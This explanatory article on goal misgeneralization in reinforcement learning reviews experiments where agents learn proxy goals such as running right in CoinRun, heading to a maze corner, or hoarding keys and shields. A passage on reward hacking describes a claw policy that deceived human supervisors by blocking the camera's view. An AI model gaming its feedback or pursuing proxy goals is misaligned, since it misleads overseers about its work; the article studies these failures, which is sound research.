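# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning and the range of proxy goals that agents learn

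## How an agent can be rewarded for one goal and learn another

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does. Training adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. Designers choose the reward to express a goal they have in mind, and they usually judge progress by whether the score rises. Designers who judge progress this way can miss goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns high reward throughout training but then, in a new kind of situation, skilfully pursues something other than what they rewarded.

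The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over chasms, dodges saws and enemies, and tries to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent can do very well on these levels either by heading for the coin or by ignoring it and always going right.

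### Reward, policy and training

At each step the CoinRun agent receives an observation, a colour image 64 pixels wide and 64 high, and picks one of 15 actions. The rule that maps observations to actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network implements the policy, and learning consists of changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average total of reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

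$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that the agent gets at step $t$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ of the game, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1. Langosco and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$, so a coin reached at step 100 counts for about 9.05 points instead of 10, and the agent gains slightly by being quick.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and adjusting the network on the record of that play, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. It also limits each round of adjustment by removing any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction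 (20 per cent in the CoinRun experiments) of its value at the start of the round.

The expectation in "better than expected" comes from the critic, a learned part of the network that estimates from the current screen how much reward is still to come. Another part, the actor, chooses the actions. If the critic's estimate is 6 and the play that follows brings in 9, PPO makes the actions in between more likely. In the CoinRun agents, the actor and the critic were separate networks on top of a shared one that processed the image. Only the actor moves the character, and the critic has no influence on play after training. The two can learn to respond to different features of the same game, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

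In CoinRun, the agent does not see its reward, because its only input is the game image, which doesn't display points. The reward affects the agent only through the weight changes that PPO makes afterward. Those changes strengthen whatever habits of play preceded the 10 points. The habits might depend on seeing the coin, seeing the wall beside it, or neither.

### Fresh levels and changed levels

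CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not played before (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program randomly generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. In CoinRun, it varies the number and type of platform sections, the position of the crates, and the position and type of the obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right, according to the game's published description. The correlation between the coin and the right end of the level was therefore already in the benchmark, so nobody had to add it to the training levels.

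Varying the levels is meant to stop agents from memorizing them. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did much worse on the new levels in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In another experiment, they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several, but randomizing the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, far into the range where memorizing is no longer an effective strategy.

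Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator can't show whether it learned to seek the coin or to run right. Every new level has its coin at the right, so both kinds of agent score the same no matter how many levels are tested. To tell them apart, a tester has to go out of distribution, which means using kinds of situations that rarely or never occurred in training. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin to a random reachable place and leaving the rest of the game unchanged. Their agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

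### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent in a changed environment keeps its skills but scores badly on the real reward because it behaves as though it were maximizing a different one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition to learning systems of any kind. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, and they do not require the system to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. A learned goal in this sense describes how a system behaves. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to that description is a separate and harder question.

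Langosco and colleagues support their definition with a formal test of whether a policy is goal-directed, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they never formally define how low "low reward" must be. CoinRun does need some baseline, because an agent that ignores coins will still bump into a few. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could learn the task with a little further training, much sooner than an agent trained from scratch. An agent that already runs and jumps well would presumably meet this requirement.

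Both definitions exclude agents that simply act incompetently. Langosco and colleagues give an example from CoinRun in the slides for their conference talk, in which a change of contrast corrupts the image and the agent's skills fail. Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down in a three-dimensional world, and it got stuck near the top of the map. These failures of capability can be harmful, but the agent isn't pursuing a goal when they happen. They also need a different remedy from goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) shows this with a thought experiment about an agent that plans with two learned models, one to predict the results of its actions and another to rate those results. Better predictions will probably make the agent more competent. If the ratings are systematically wrong, though, better predictions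 also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

Reward hacking is a different failure, but it is easily confused with goal misgeneralization because the word "proxy" is used for both. An agent that hacks its reward gets a high score in a way the designers did not want, because they specified the reward badly. Ngo and colleagues cite a simulated claw that human supervisors rewarded for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the supervisors rewarded it. The proxy in that case is the reward itself, which is a flawed substitute for what the designers wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the proxy is the goal the agent has learned to pursue, and the reward can be faultless. The agent's score in the situation where things go wrong helps distinguish the two failures, since the claw policy gets a high score there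 and a CoinRun agent that has run past the coin gets zero.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the CoinRun reward correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. That is true of every level, including those with the coin in the middle. But no such level appeared in training, so a reward function that gave 10 points for reaching the end of the level would have produced the same rewards on every training level. Shah and colleagues therefore describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified, whereas in reward hacking it is incorrect. A single system can have both faults if its designers reward the wrong thing and the agent then generalizes badly from that.

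### Two conditions, and why they do not settle the outcome

Langosco and colleagues state two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills. Otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves and fails when the environment changes, which is a failure of capability. Second, there must be a proxy, another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it in the new situation. This second condition follows almost from the definition, because the agent did well in training, so whatever goal it pursued there must have brought in reward.

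Langosco and colleagues call both conditions quite weak, since almost every real-world problem needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the wrong goal, because neither rules out learning the intended one. On the CoinRun training levels, for example, the policy "go to the coin" scores just as well as "go right".

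In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study distinguishing levels, which are game levels where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce reward. They assume that training ends with a policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that if distinguishing levels make up a share of training no larger than $\varepsilon$, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls well short on the intended goal in a new environment where distinguishing levels are common. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize the possibility of misgeneralization and do not model the learner's inductive bias.

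Inductive bias is the tendency of a learner to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues write that this bias and random effects, such as the network's initial weights, determine which of two policies an agent learns when both do well in training. Langosco and colleagues expect inductive bias to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they rest on simpler features or bring in reward more often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) go further in *CoinRun*, a paper that presents their own remedy for the problem, and write that the system selects the simplest goal compatible with the data. That may be right, but it is of little use for prediction until someone specifies how to measure simplicity. A small picture of a coin and a direction of travel both seem simple to a person, but what a person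 finds simple may differ from what a given network learns first.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Whether a right-running agent has learned an arbitrary goal, as it appears to have, depends on what "arbitrary" means. The word has at least three senses that are easy to confuse.

A successful agent's learned goal is hardly ever arbitrary in the sense of being unrelated to what the designers rewarded. An agent that just stood on the first crate would have earned nothing, and PPO would have trained the habit away, while running right earned the full reward on level after level. But this holds only for situations that occur in the training levels. If no training level had a green sky, an agent that ran right under any other sky but turned back under a green one would have earned the same reward as one that always ran right. Its reaction to green skies would then be unrelated to what the designers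 rewarded.

The goal an agent will learn can also be unpredictable before training, even to someone who knows the levels, reward, network and algorithm. Langosco and colleagues warn that if complex tasks contain many proxies, it may be very hard to predict which objectives trained systems will have. They leave the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn to future work. The difficulty may come from our lack of a good enough theory. Shah and colleagues concede that their framework does not predict which goal an agent will learn, but they expect inductive biases typically to make one goal much more likely than another, in which case a better theory would help. The difficulty may instead come from chance. If two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the levels, end with different goals, a theory of the task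 can at best give the probability of each goal.

Lastly, it can mean *of no significance to a human*. In a toy game, this sense hardly separates the proxy goal from the intended one, because nobody cares about reaching the right-hand side of the screen or about the coin, except that the designers chose the coin. The sense matters more in Langosco and colleagues' comparison with evolution. Evolution selected humans for the number of their descendants, but humans mostly pursue other things, such as food and love, that tended to go along with having descendants. Love is a proxy goal in the same way that running right is. It is closely related to what evolution selected for, and an observer might have had trouble predicting it, but it is very important to the people who pursue it.

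## What the misgeneralizing agents pursued

The founding experiments on goal misgeneralization date from 2022 and 2023. Langosco and colleagues describe their 2022 experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of the problem, and Shah and colleagues added more cases later that year. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained an agent until it did well, changed something about its situation, and watched what it did with its skills.

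Several descriptions of an agent's goal usually fit the same behaviour, so watching it fail isn't enough to identify the goal. A CoinRun agent that ends up at the right-hand end of the level may be moving right, heading for the wall, or going to the spot where coins used to be. Langosco and colleagues needed only one plausible proxy for their main argument, and they say that others might fit. Choosing between the descriptions requires a second test in which they predict different behaviour. Researchers ran such tests on some of the agents, and we know less about what the others pursued.

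### CoinRun: right, wall or coin?

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps and found the same behaviour across several random seeds. The agents chose each action from the current image alone, so an agent that had run past a coin and lost sight of it had no information that the coin was there. Its failure to turn back therefore shows very little about the goal it had learned.

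Cases where an agent ignores a coin that is still on the screen are more informative. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent in the same way and showed it jumping up and down indefinitely at the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. The problem persisted when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that has memory. Their agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored coins in the middle. In some of their videos, it stays at the end until time runs out and scores nothing.

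"Reach the coin" therefore describes the learned goal poorly. The remaining candidates, "move right" and "reach the wall", both fit every training level. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the end wall. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or turn back after passing it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

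The agent kept going right after passing the wall, which is good evidence that it had learned to "move right" rather than "reach the wall". One reservation is that every successful training level ended at the coin, so a wall-seeking agent would have had no experience of what to do after arriving and no reason to learn to stop. But it would also have had no reason to keep going right once the wall was behind it. The test can't distinguish moving right from moving away from the starting point, because the character always starts on the left.

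### The critic learned a different proxy

Langosco and colleagues compared the reward that the agent's critic expected was still to come in 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character stood just to the left of the wall. The actor, which chooses the moves, then took the character through the wall and away from the position that the critic rated highest. So the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to expect reward at the wall, and neither had learned to respond to the coin as the designers intended.

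Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, but they don't say what the biases are. The difference may come from their tasks. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will arrive, and a tall wall coming into view is an excellent sign that it will be soon. The actor only has to pick a button, and pressing right is nearly always correct in CoinRun, whether or not the wall is in view, so the actor has less need to recognize the wall.

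The mismatch did not reduce the agent's reward in training, because the level ended before the two could diverge. But it means that an agent's value estimates may not show its goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

A third, weaker piece of evidence about the critic comes from calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter its estimate. Langosco and colleagues found that the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but it was hard to tell whether a given object raised or lowered the estimate. Buzzsaws, which kill the character, sometimes seemed to raise it. They allow that the coin might still somewhat affect the critic's estimate. The comparison of 950 images is easier to interpret because it measures the coin's effect directly.

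### Did the agents ignore the coin completely?

Armstrong and colleagues tested their standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A baseline that had learned nothing, and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. The agent's score is therefore only weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

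The gap of 3.63 percentage points amounts to about 1,800 levels in 50,000, too many to be due to chance in which levels were drawn. But an attraction to coins may play no part in it. The trained agent avoids monsters and lava and gets stuck less often, so it probably covers more of each level and runs into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap. Their comparison can't confirm it, because the baseline lacks both the trained agent's skills and any attraction to the coin.

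Shah and colleagues made a better comparison by testing the same trained agents with the coin visible and with it invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, agents from 10 random seeds earned nearly the same reward either way, so they seem to have collected coins only by accident.

Langosco and colleagues got a slightly different result. They worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and found that their agents missed the visible coin less often, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. This suggests that seeing the coin had some effect on these agents.

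The two teams' agents differed in several ways that could explain this. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. We can't use the percentages from Armstrong and colleagues to decide between the two teams' findings. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different from the earlier ones, and that a co-author of the earlier paper confirmed to them that the baselines were different.

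"Moves right and ignores the coin" accurately describes Shah and colleagues' agents, as far as anyone can measure. For Langosco and colleagues' agents, it is a good approximation but may leave out a weak tendency to move towards the coin. The critic's value estimates don't depend on the coin, but this doesn't rule out such a tendency, because the actor chooses the agent's moves.

### The corner of the maze

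In the second of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is normally in a random spot. Following an idea of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, they trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. (They also ran a second maze experiment, which set the colour of the target against its shape.)

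"Up and to the right" describes this agent's goal much less accurately than "right" describes the CoinRun agent's. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one direct route between any two points. The route to the corner may turn left or down, so an agent that only moved up or right would soon get stuck in a dead end. The agent also can't be replaying a fixed series of moves, because every maze is new. It can find its way through unfamiliar corridors to the corner where the cheese used to be.

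Someone might object that going to the old place is just a broken habit, with no goal behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a formal test to answer this kind of objection. The test compares two explanations of a path $\tau$:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

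The first expression is the probability of the path given an agent with goal $R$, averaged over all the goals on a list. The second is the probability of the path given a "device" $d$, a simple rule that picks each move by looking only at what is directly ahead, averaged over all such rules. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of the goals and rules, and here they were equal within each list. The path counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher.

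The test estimates the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent. It was applied to paths on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The estimate was 0.9999 for a path that took the shortest route to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, as the maze agent does. It was only 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random unless it happened to meet the old route.

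These figures support the distinction between having the wrong goal and having no goal, but they don't measure the maze agent. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths with a script and designed the first kind to match what they had seen in the maze. They also warn that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments because there are too many goals and rules to average over.

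### Keys and chests

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent got its reward at the moment it completed the proxy goal. The third game, Keys and Chests, is different because the proxy goal earns nothing by itself. Langosco and colleagues adapted it from another Procgen game, Heist, to carry out a proposal Matthew Barnett made in 2019. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests, and any key it touches goes into its inventory. If it touches a chest while it has a key, it opens the chest, uses up one key, and gets a reward.

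Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with 4 keys and 8 chests, for example, the agent could open at most 4 chests, so each key was worth one reward and the number of keys limited the agent's score. The chests needed less attention because there were always more than enough. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With 8 keys and 4 chests, the agent could still open 4 chests, but 4 of the keys were useless.

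The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. This brought no extra reward, and it reduced the agent's discounted return, which counts later rewards for slightly less, because it delayed the remaining chests. The game shows the keys in the inventory as pictures in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures while there were still chests to open.

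Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent might instead have learned to collect all the keys first and then go to all the chests. This would explain the detours, but not why the agent chased the pictures of keys it already had, a mistake that an agent drawn to keys would be likely to make.

Training never rewarded the agent for picking up keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it is less sparse than the intended goal of opening chests. The agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest, so it picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests. Early in training, when the agent still moves clumsily, it will often find a key and then never reach a chest.

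Even before a chest opens, the training algorithm, PPO, can strengthen the agent's habit of collecting keys. Once the critic has learned that an agent with a key usually gets a reward soon, its estimate of future reward rises when the agent picks one up. This rise leads PPO to make the last few actions more likely. The habit was useful in training because every key made another reward possible. Training had stopped by the time of the test, so nothing corrected the habit when the extra keys became worthless.

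### Shields after the monsters are gone

Monster Gridworld, one of the games Shah and colleagues made, also involves an intermediate step, but this one prevents a loss instead of leading to a gain. The agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple is worth 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point if one catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. Picking up a shield earns no points.

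The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters are present and on apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes that short, an agent does well whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only when there are monsters. The researchers then let the agents play for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters in that time, which makes shields useless for the rest of the episode. The agents' input covers the whole grid, so they could observe that no monsters remained.

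For each length of training episode, Shah and colleagues trained 10 agents, left out the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields at about the same rate as a randomly moving agent, which suggests that they were only running into them by chance. The agents trained on shorter episodes kept collecting shields.

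The short-trained agents had learned roughly the right priorities for when there were monsters. When the monsters disappeared, the agents shifted somewhat towards apples, though much less than they should have, so "collect shields" is too simple a description of their goal. Shah and colleagues place the learned goal in the middle of a spectrum that runs from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them.

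One of the researchers recalls, in an online discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the team's post about its paper, that they had the mechanism in mind from the beginning but had to adjust the game quite a bit to get clean results. In an early version, the agents learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters too fast to escape. In another version, the agents seemed to wander without much planning, possibly because an apple or a shield was always close by.

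Monster Gridworld shows that an agent can learn the goal of collecting shields, but it gives little evidence of how often agents would learn similar goals in a game that nobody had adjusted. Shah and colleagues say the same of many of their examples, which they designed to display goal misgeneralization.

### Following a partner who is wrong

Unlike the other agents, the Cultural Transmission agent wasn't built to show goal misgeneralization. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, wanted an agent that could learn from others by watching them. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call it an example that they didn't design.

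The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles, and has to visit a set of coloured spheres repeatedly in the right order. The order changes each episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent always earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. The reverse of the correct order also counts as correct, so with five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

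The agent rarely had to guess in training, because its partner, a scripted bot, visited the spheres in the correct order. The bot disappeared for parts of an episode, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. Bhoopchand and colleagues rewarded the agent only for the spheres it visited itself, never for following the bot. In a separate task, they also trained the network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. Without this task, the agents didn't learn to solve the game even partially. So this task, as well as the reward, pushed the network to attend to the bot.

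Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the agent's partner, a bot, showed it one of the two correct directions around the spheres. Both directions earn the same reward, but across all trials the agent followed the bot's direction in every cycle it completed.

Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a bad partner, an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They tested each kind of partner with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1. Following an anti-expert through ten spheres would earn 1 point for the first and lose 9 for the rest, for a total of −8. The worlds weren't too hard for the agent, because with a good partner it did about as well as the expert.

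"Repeat what the partner did" describes this agent's goal better than "stay close to the partner". Bhoopchand and colleagues had the partner, a bot, show a wrong route and then disappear, and the agent went on repeating that route by itself. They didn't establish whether the agent remembers a path through the world or the order of the spheres. Moving the spheres when the bot disappears would show which it is.

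The agent may instead have been pursuing points all along and relying on its partner to find them. But its own past reward is one of its inputs, so it had the information that it was losing points with one sphere after another. An agent that was pursuing points and could use this information would have stopped following. It may, however, never have learned to use it. Bhoopchand and colleagues aren't surprised by the result, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, and a lost point had therefore never been a sign that the partner was wrong.

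The agent may have had the wrong goal, or it may have lacked a skill. To do well with a bad partner, it would have had to work out the correct order by trial and error, which it couldn't do. When Bhoopchand and colleagues left the partner bot out for a whole episode, the agent failed to solve the task.

The reason lies in how they trained it. They measured how much an agent relied on its partner with a score that they called the cultural transmission metric:

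$$CT=\frac{(A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}})/2-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the three values of $A$ are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the full episode, for the first half, or not at all. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows the expert but forgets everything afterwards gets about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers gets about 1.

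In an early experiment with small, flat worlds, the metric rose to 0.75 and then nearly to 1, but fell back towards 0 once the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the bot. This was a success in terms of reward, but Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learned from others. When they trained the final agent, they made the worlds harder whenever the metric rose too high, which kept the metric between about 0.75 and 0.85 and, in effect, kept the agent dependent on the bot.

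The final agent clearly did something skilful that harmed its score, but by Shah and colleagues' definition, this counts as goal misgeneralization only if a little more training would teach it the task. It might meet that requirement, since a similar agent learned to experiment in simpler worlds. But the capabilities they list for it are moving around the environment and imitating another agent, and neither of these is enough to find the order alone.

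### The learned goals by kind

In all these cases, the learned goal was clearly connected to the reward, but the type of connection varied. During training, the coin was always in the same direction and the cheese was always in the same place, so the agent could collect the reward without paying attention to the object that produced it. Keys and shields helped agents get or keep points. The partner's behavior gave the agent information about where the points were. The table includes the CoinRun critic for comparison, although it doesn't pursue anything itself.

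| Kind of goal | Agent | Learned goal | Relation to reward in training | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | CoinRun actor | Move right | The coin was always at the right-hand end, so moving right led to the reward | The coin is somewhere else |
| Place | Corner-maze agent | Reach the top right corner | The cheese was always there, so arriving earned the reward | The cheese is somewhere else |
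| Place | CoinRun critic | None of its own; it gives its highest estimates beside the end wall | The wall was always next to the coin | The coin is somewhere else, or the character can pass through the wall |
| Intermediate step | Keys and Chests agent | Collect keys, and sometimes visit chests | Keys earned nothing, but each one could open a chest | There are more keys than chests |
| Intermediate step | Monster Gridworld agent, 25-step training | Collect shields, even at the expense of apples | Shields earned nothing, but they prevented losses while there were monsters | The monsters are gone |
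| Imitation | Cultural Transmission agent | Repeat the partner's route | Following earned nothing, but the partner's route led to the rewarded spheres | The partner leads the agent to the wrong spheres |

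## How training data narrow the set of possible goals

The learned goals in the table above are of several kinds, but each earned high reward on the training levels. Training selects goals by elimination. A level counts against a goal if pursuing it there loses reward, and has no effect on goals that earn full reward on that level.

The next table shows this for four goals that a CoinRun agent might learn. Each cell gives the result for an agent that pursues the goal competently.

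| Level | Go to the coin | Move right | Go to the wall | Go to the coin if it is by the wall, otherwise move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the right-hand wall | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Coin some way beyond a wall that the character can walk through | Reward | Reward | None | Reward |
| Coin beside the level's only wall, at the left-hand end | Reward | None | Reward | Reward |
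| Coin in the middle, off the path of a character running right | Reward | None | None | None |

The misgeneralizing CoinRun agents were trained only on levels like those in the top row, which rule out none of the four goals. A coin beyond a permeable wall would rule out "go to the wall", and a coin at the left end would rule out "move right". A coin in the middle is the most useful for training because it rules out every goal except the intended one.

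PPO eliminates goals gradually, because it only strengthens or weakens the agent's behavioral tendencies and does not rule out goals directly. It discourages a goal only very weakly if that goal loses reward on one level in a thousand.

Evidence against a goal also has no effect unless pursuing the goal lowers reward. In Monster Gridworld, as Shah and colleagues point out, the agents trained on short episodes scored points for apples and never for shields, so their training data were enough to tell which were worth points. But always preferring shields reduced these agents' training reward only slightly, so they kept the preference.

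### Goals that no finite set of levels removes

The compound goal in the last column fails when the coin is in the middle, but an amended version, "go to the coin if it is by the wall or in the middle, otherwise move right", earns full reward on all four levels. Such a goal exists for any finite set of training levels, because an agent that goes to the coin on exactly those levels and moves right on all others earns as much in training as one that always goes to the coin. Adding levels rules out this goal but leaves another of the same form with a longer list of exceptions.

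Training data can't single out the intended goal without the learner's inductive bias. More data can still rule out some wrong goals, so that those remaining agree with the intended goal in more situations.

Shah and colleagues give a small example in which we can calculate which goals survive. A program learns to book flights for a traveller, Alice, by finding weights that explain her past choices. It scores each flight as

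$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\cdot\text{cost}+\theta_{\text{stops}}\cdot\text{stops}+\theta_{\text{night}}\cdot\text{night}$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice has chosen twice, and both times she took a non-stop night flight and turned down two flights with one stop. Her choices cost 7 and 8 units. The flights she turned down cost 4 (night) and 8 (day) the first time, and 5 (night) and 7 (day) the second time. The weights fit her choices if they satisfy three conditions:

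$$\theta_{\text{stops}}\le 3\theta_{\text{cost}},\qquad \theta_{\text{stops}}\le\theta_{\text{night}}-\theta_{\text{cost}},\qquad \theta_{\text{stops}}\le\theta_{\text{night}}+\theta_{\text{cost}}$$

Alice's true weights, −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, satisfy all three. But so do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive flights at night. Her choices don't even show that she dislikes stops, since the weights 1, 2 and 4 also fit and describe someone who likes them. If she had also chosen the cheaper of two non-stop day flights, that choice would have ruled out both wrong sets.

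### How much variety was enough

A little variety in the training data sometimes makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the training levels. When just 2 per cent of levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2 per cent is 2,000 levels. In some of these levels, moving right still earns the reward because the agent runs into the coin along the way.

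Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of every training level, and the trained agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training data can't fully explain this, because the goal "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, otherwise move right" would also have earned full reward in training. The data ruled out plain "move right", and the learner's inductive bias favoured the intended goal over the compound one.

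The same team found a similar effect in Monster Gridworld. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

The proxy goal was harder to remove in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and increased the region from size 1, where the cheese is always in the corner itself, to size 16. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew. But they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer reliably led to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising.

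One possible reason why a modest range of positions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze is that following the proxy in the maze reduced the return only slightly. If the cheese is near the corner, an agent can go to the corner first and then turn back. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the return by only about 2 per cent. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the wall gets no reward. Langosco and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

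All of these remedies depended on knowing what to vary. The researchers moved the coin because they already suspected that the agent was ignoring it. Shah and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty with diverse training data, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule a user's social life. It learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever the user prefers, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in its training data.

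### When distinguishing levels are too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about how common distinguishing levels must be to eliminate a proxy goal. They consider the intended goal $R$ and one proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for $R$. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on $R$ by more than $C$, where returns range from 0 to 1.

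A share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing, and in deployment this share rises to $\beta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1, because the agent then almost never encounters a conflict between the two goals in training but encounters one in nearly every level afterwards.

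As a reminder, their first theorem assumes that training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and that $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. To prove it, they construct a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy on every level and, on the distinguishing levels, does so in a way that costs more than $C$. If $\pi^*$ is a policy that is optimal for $R$ on every level, then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\alpha$$

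$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

where $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ are the two mixtures of levels. The training loss is at most $\alpha$ because the policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and can't lose more than 1 on the others.

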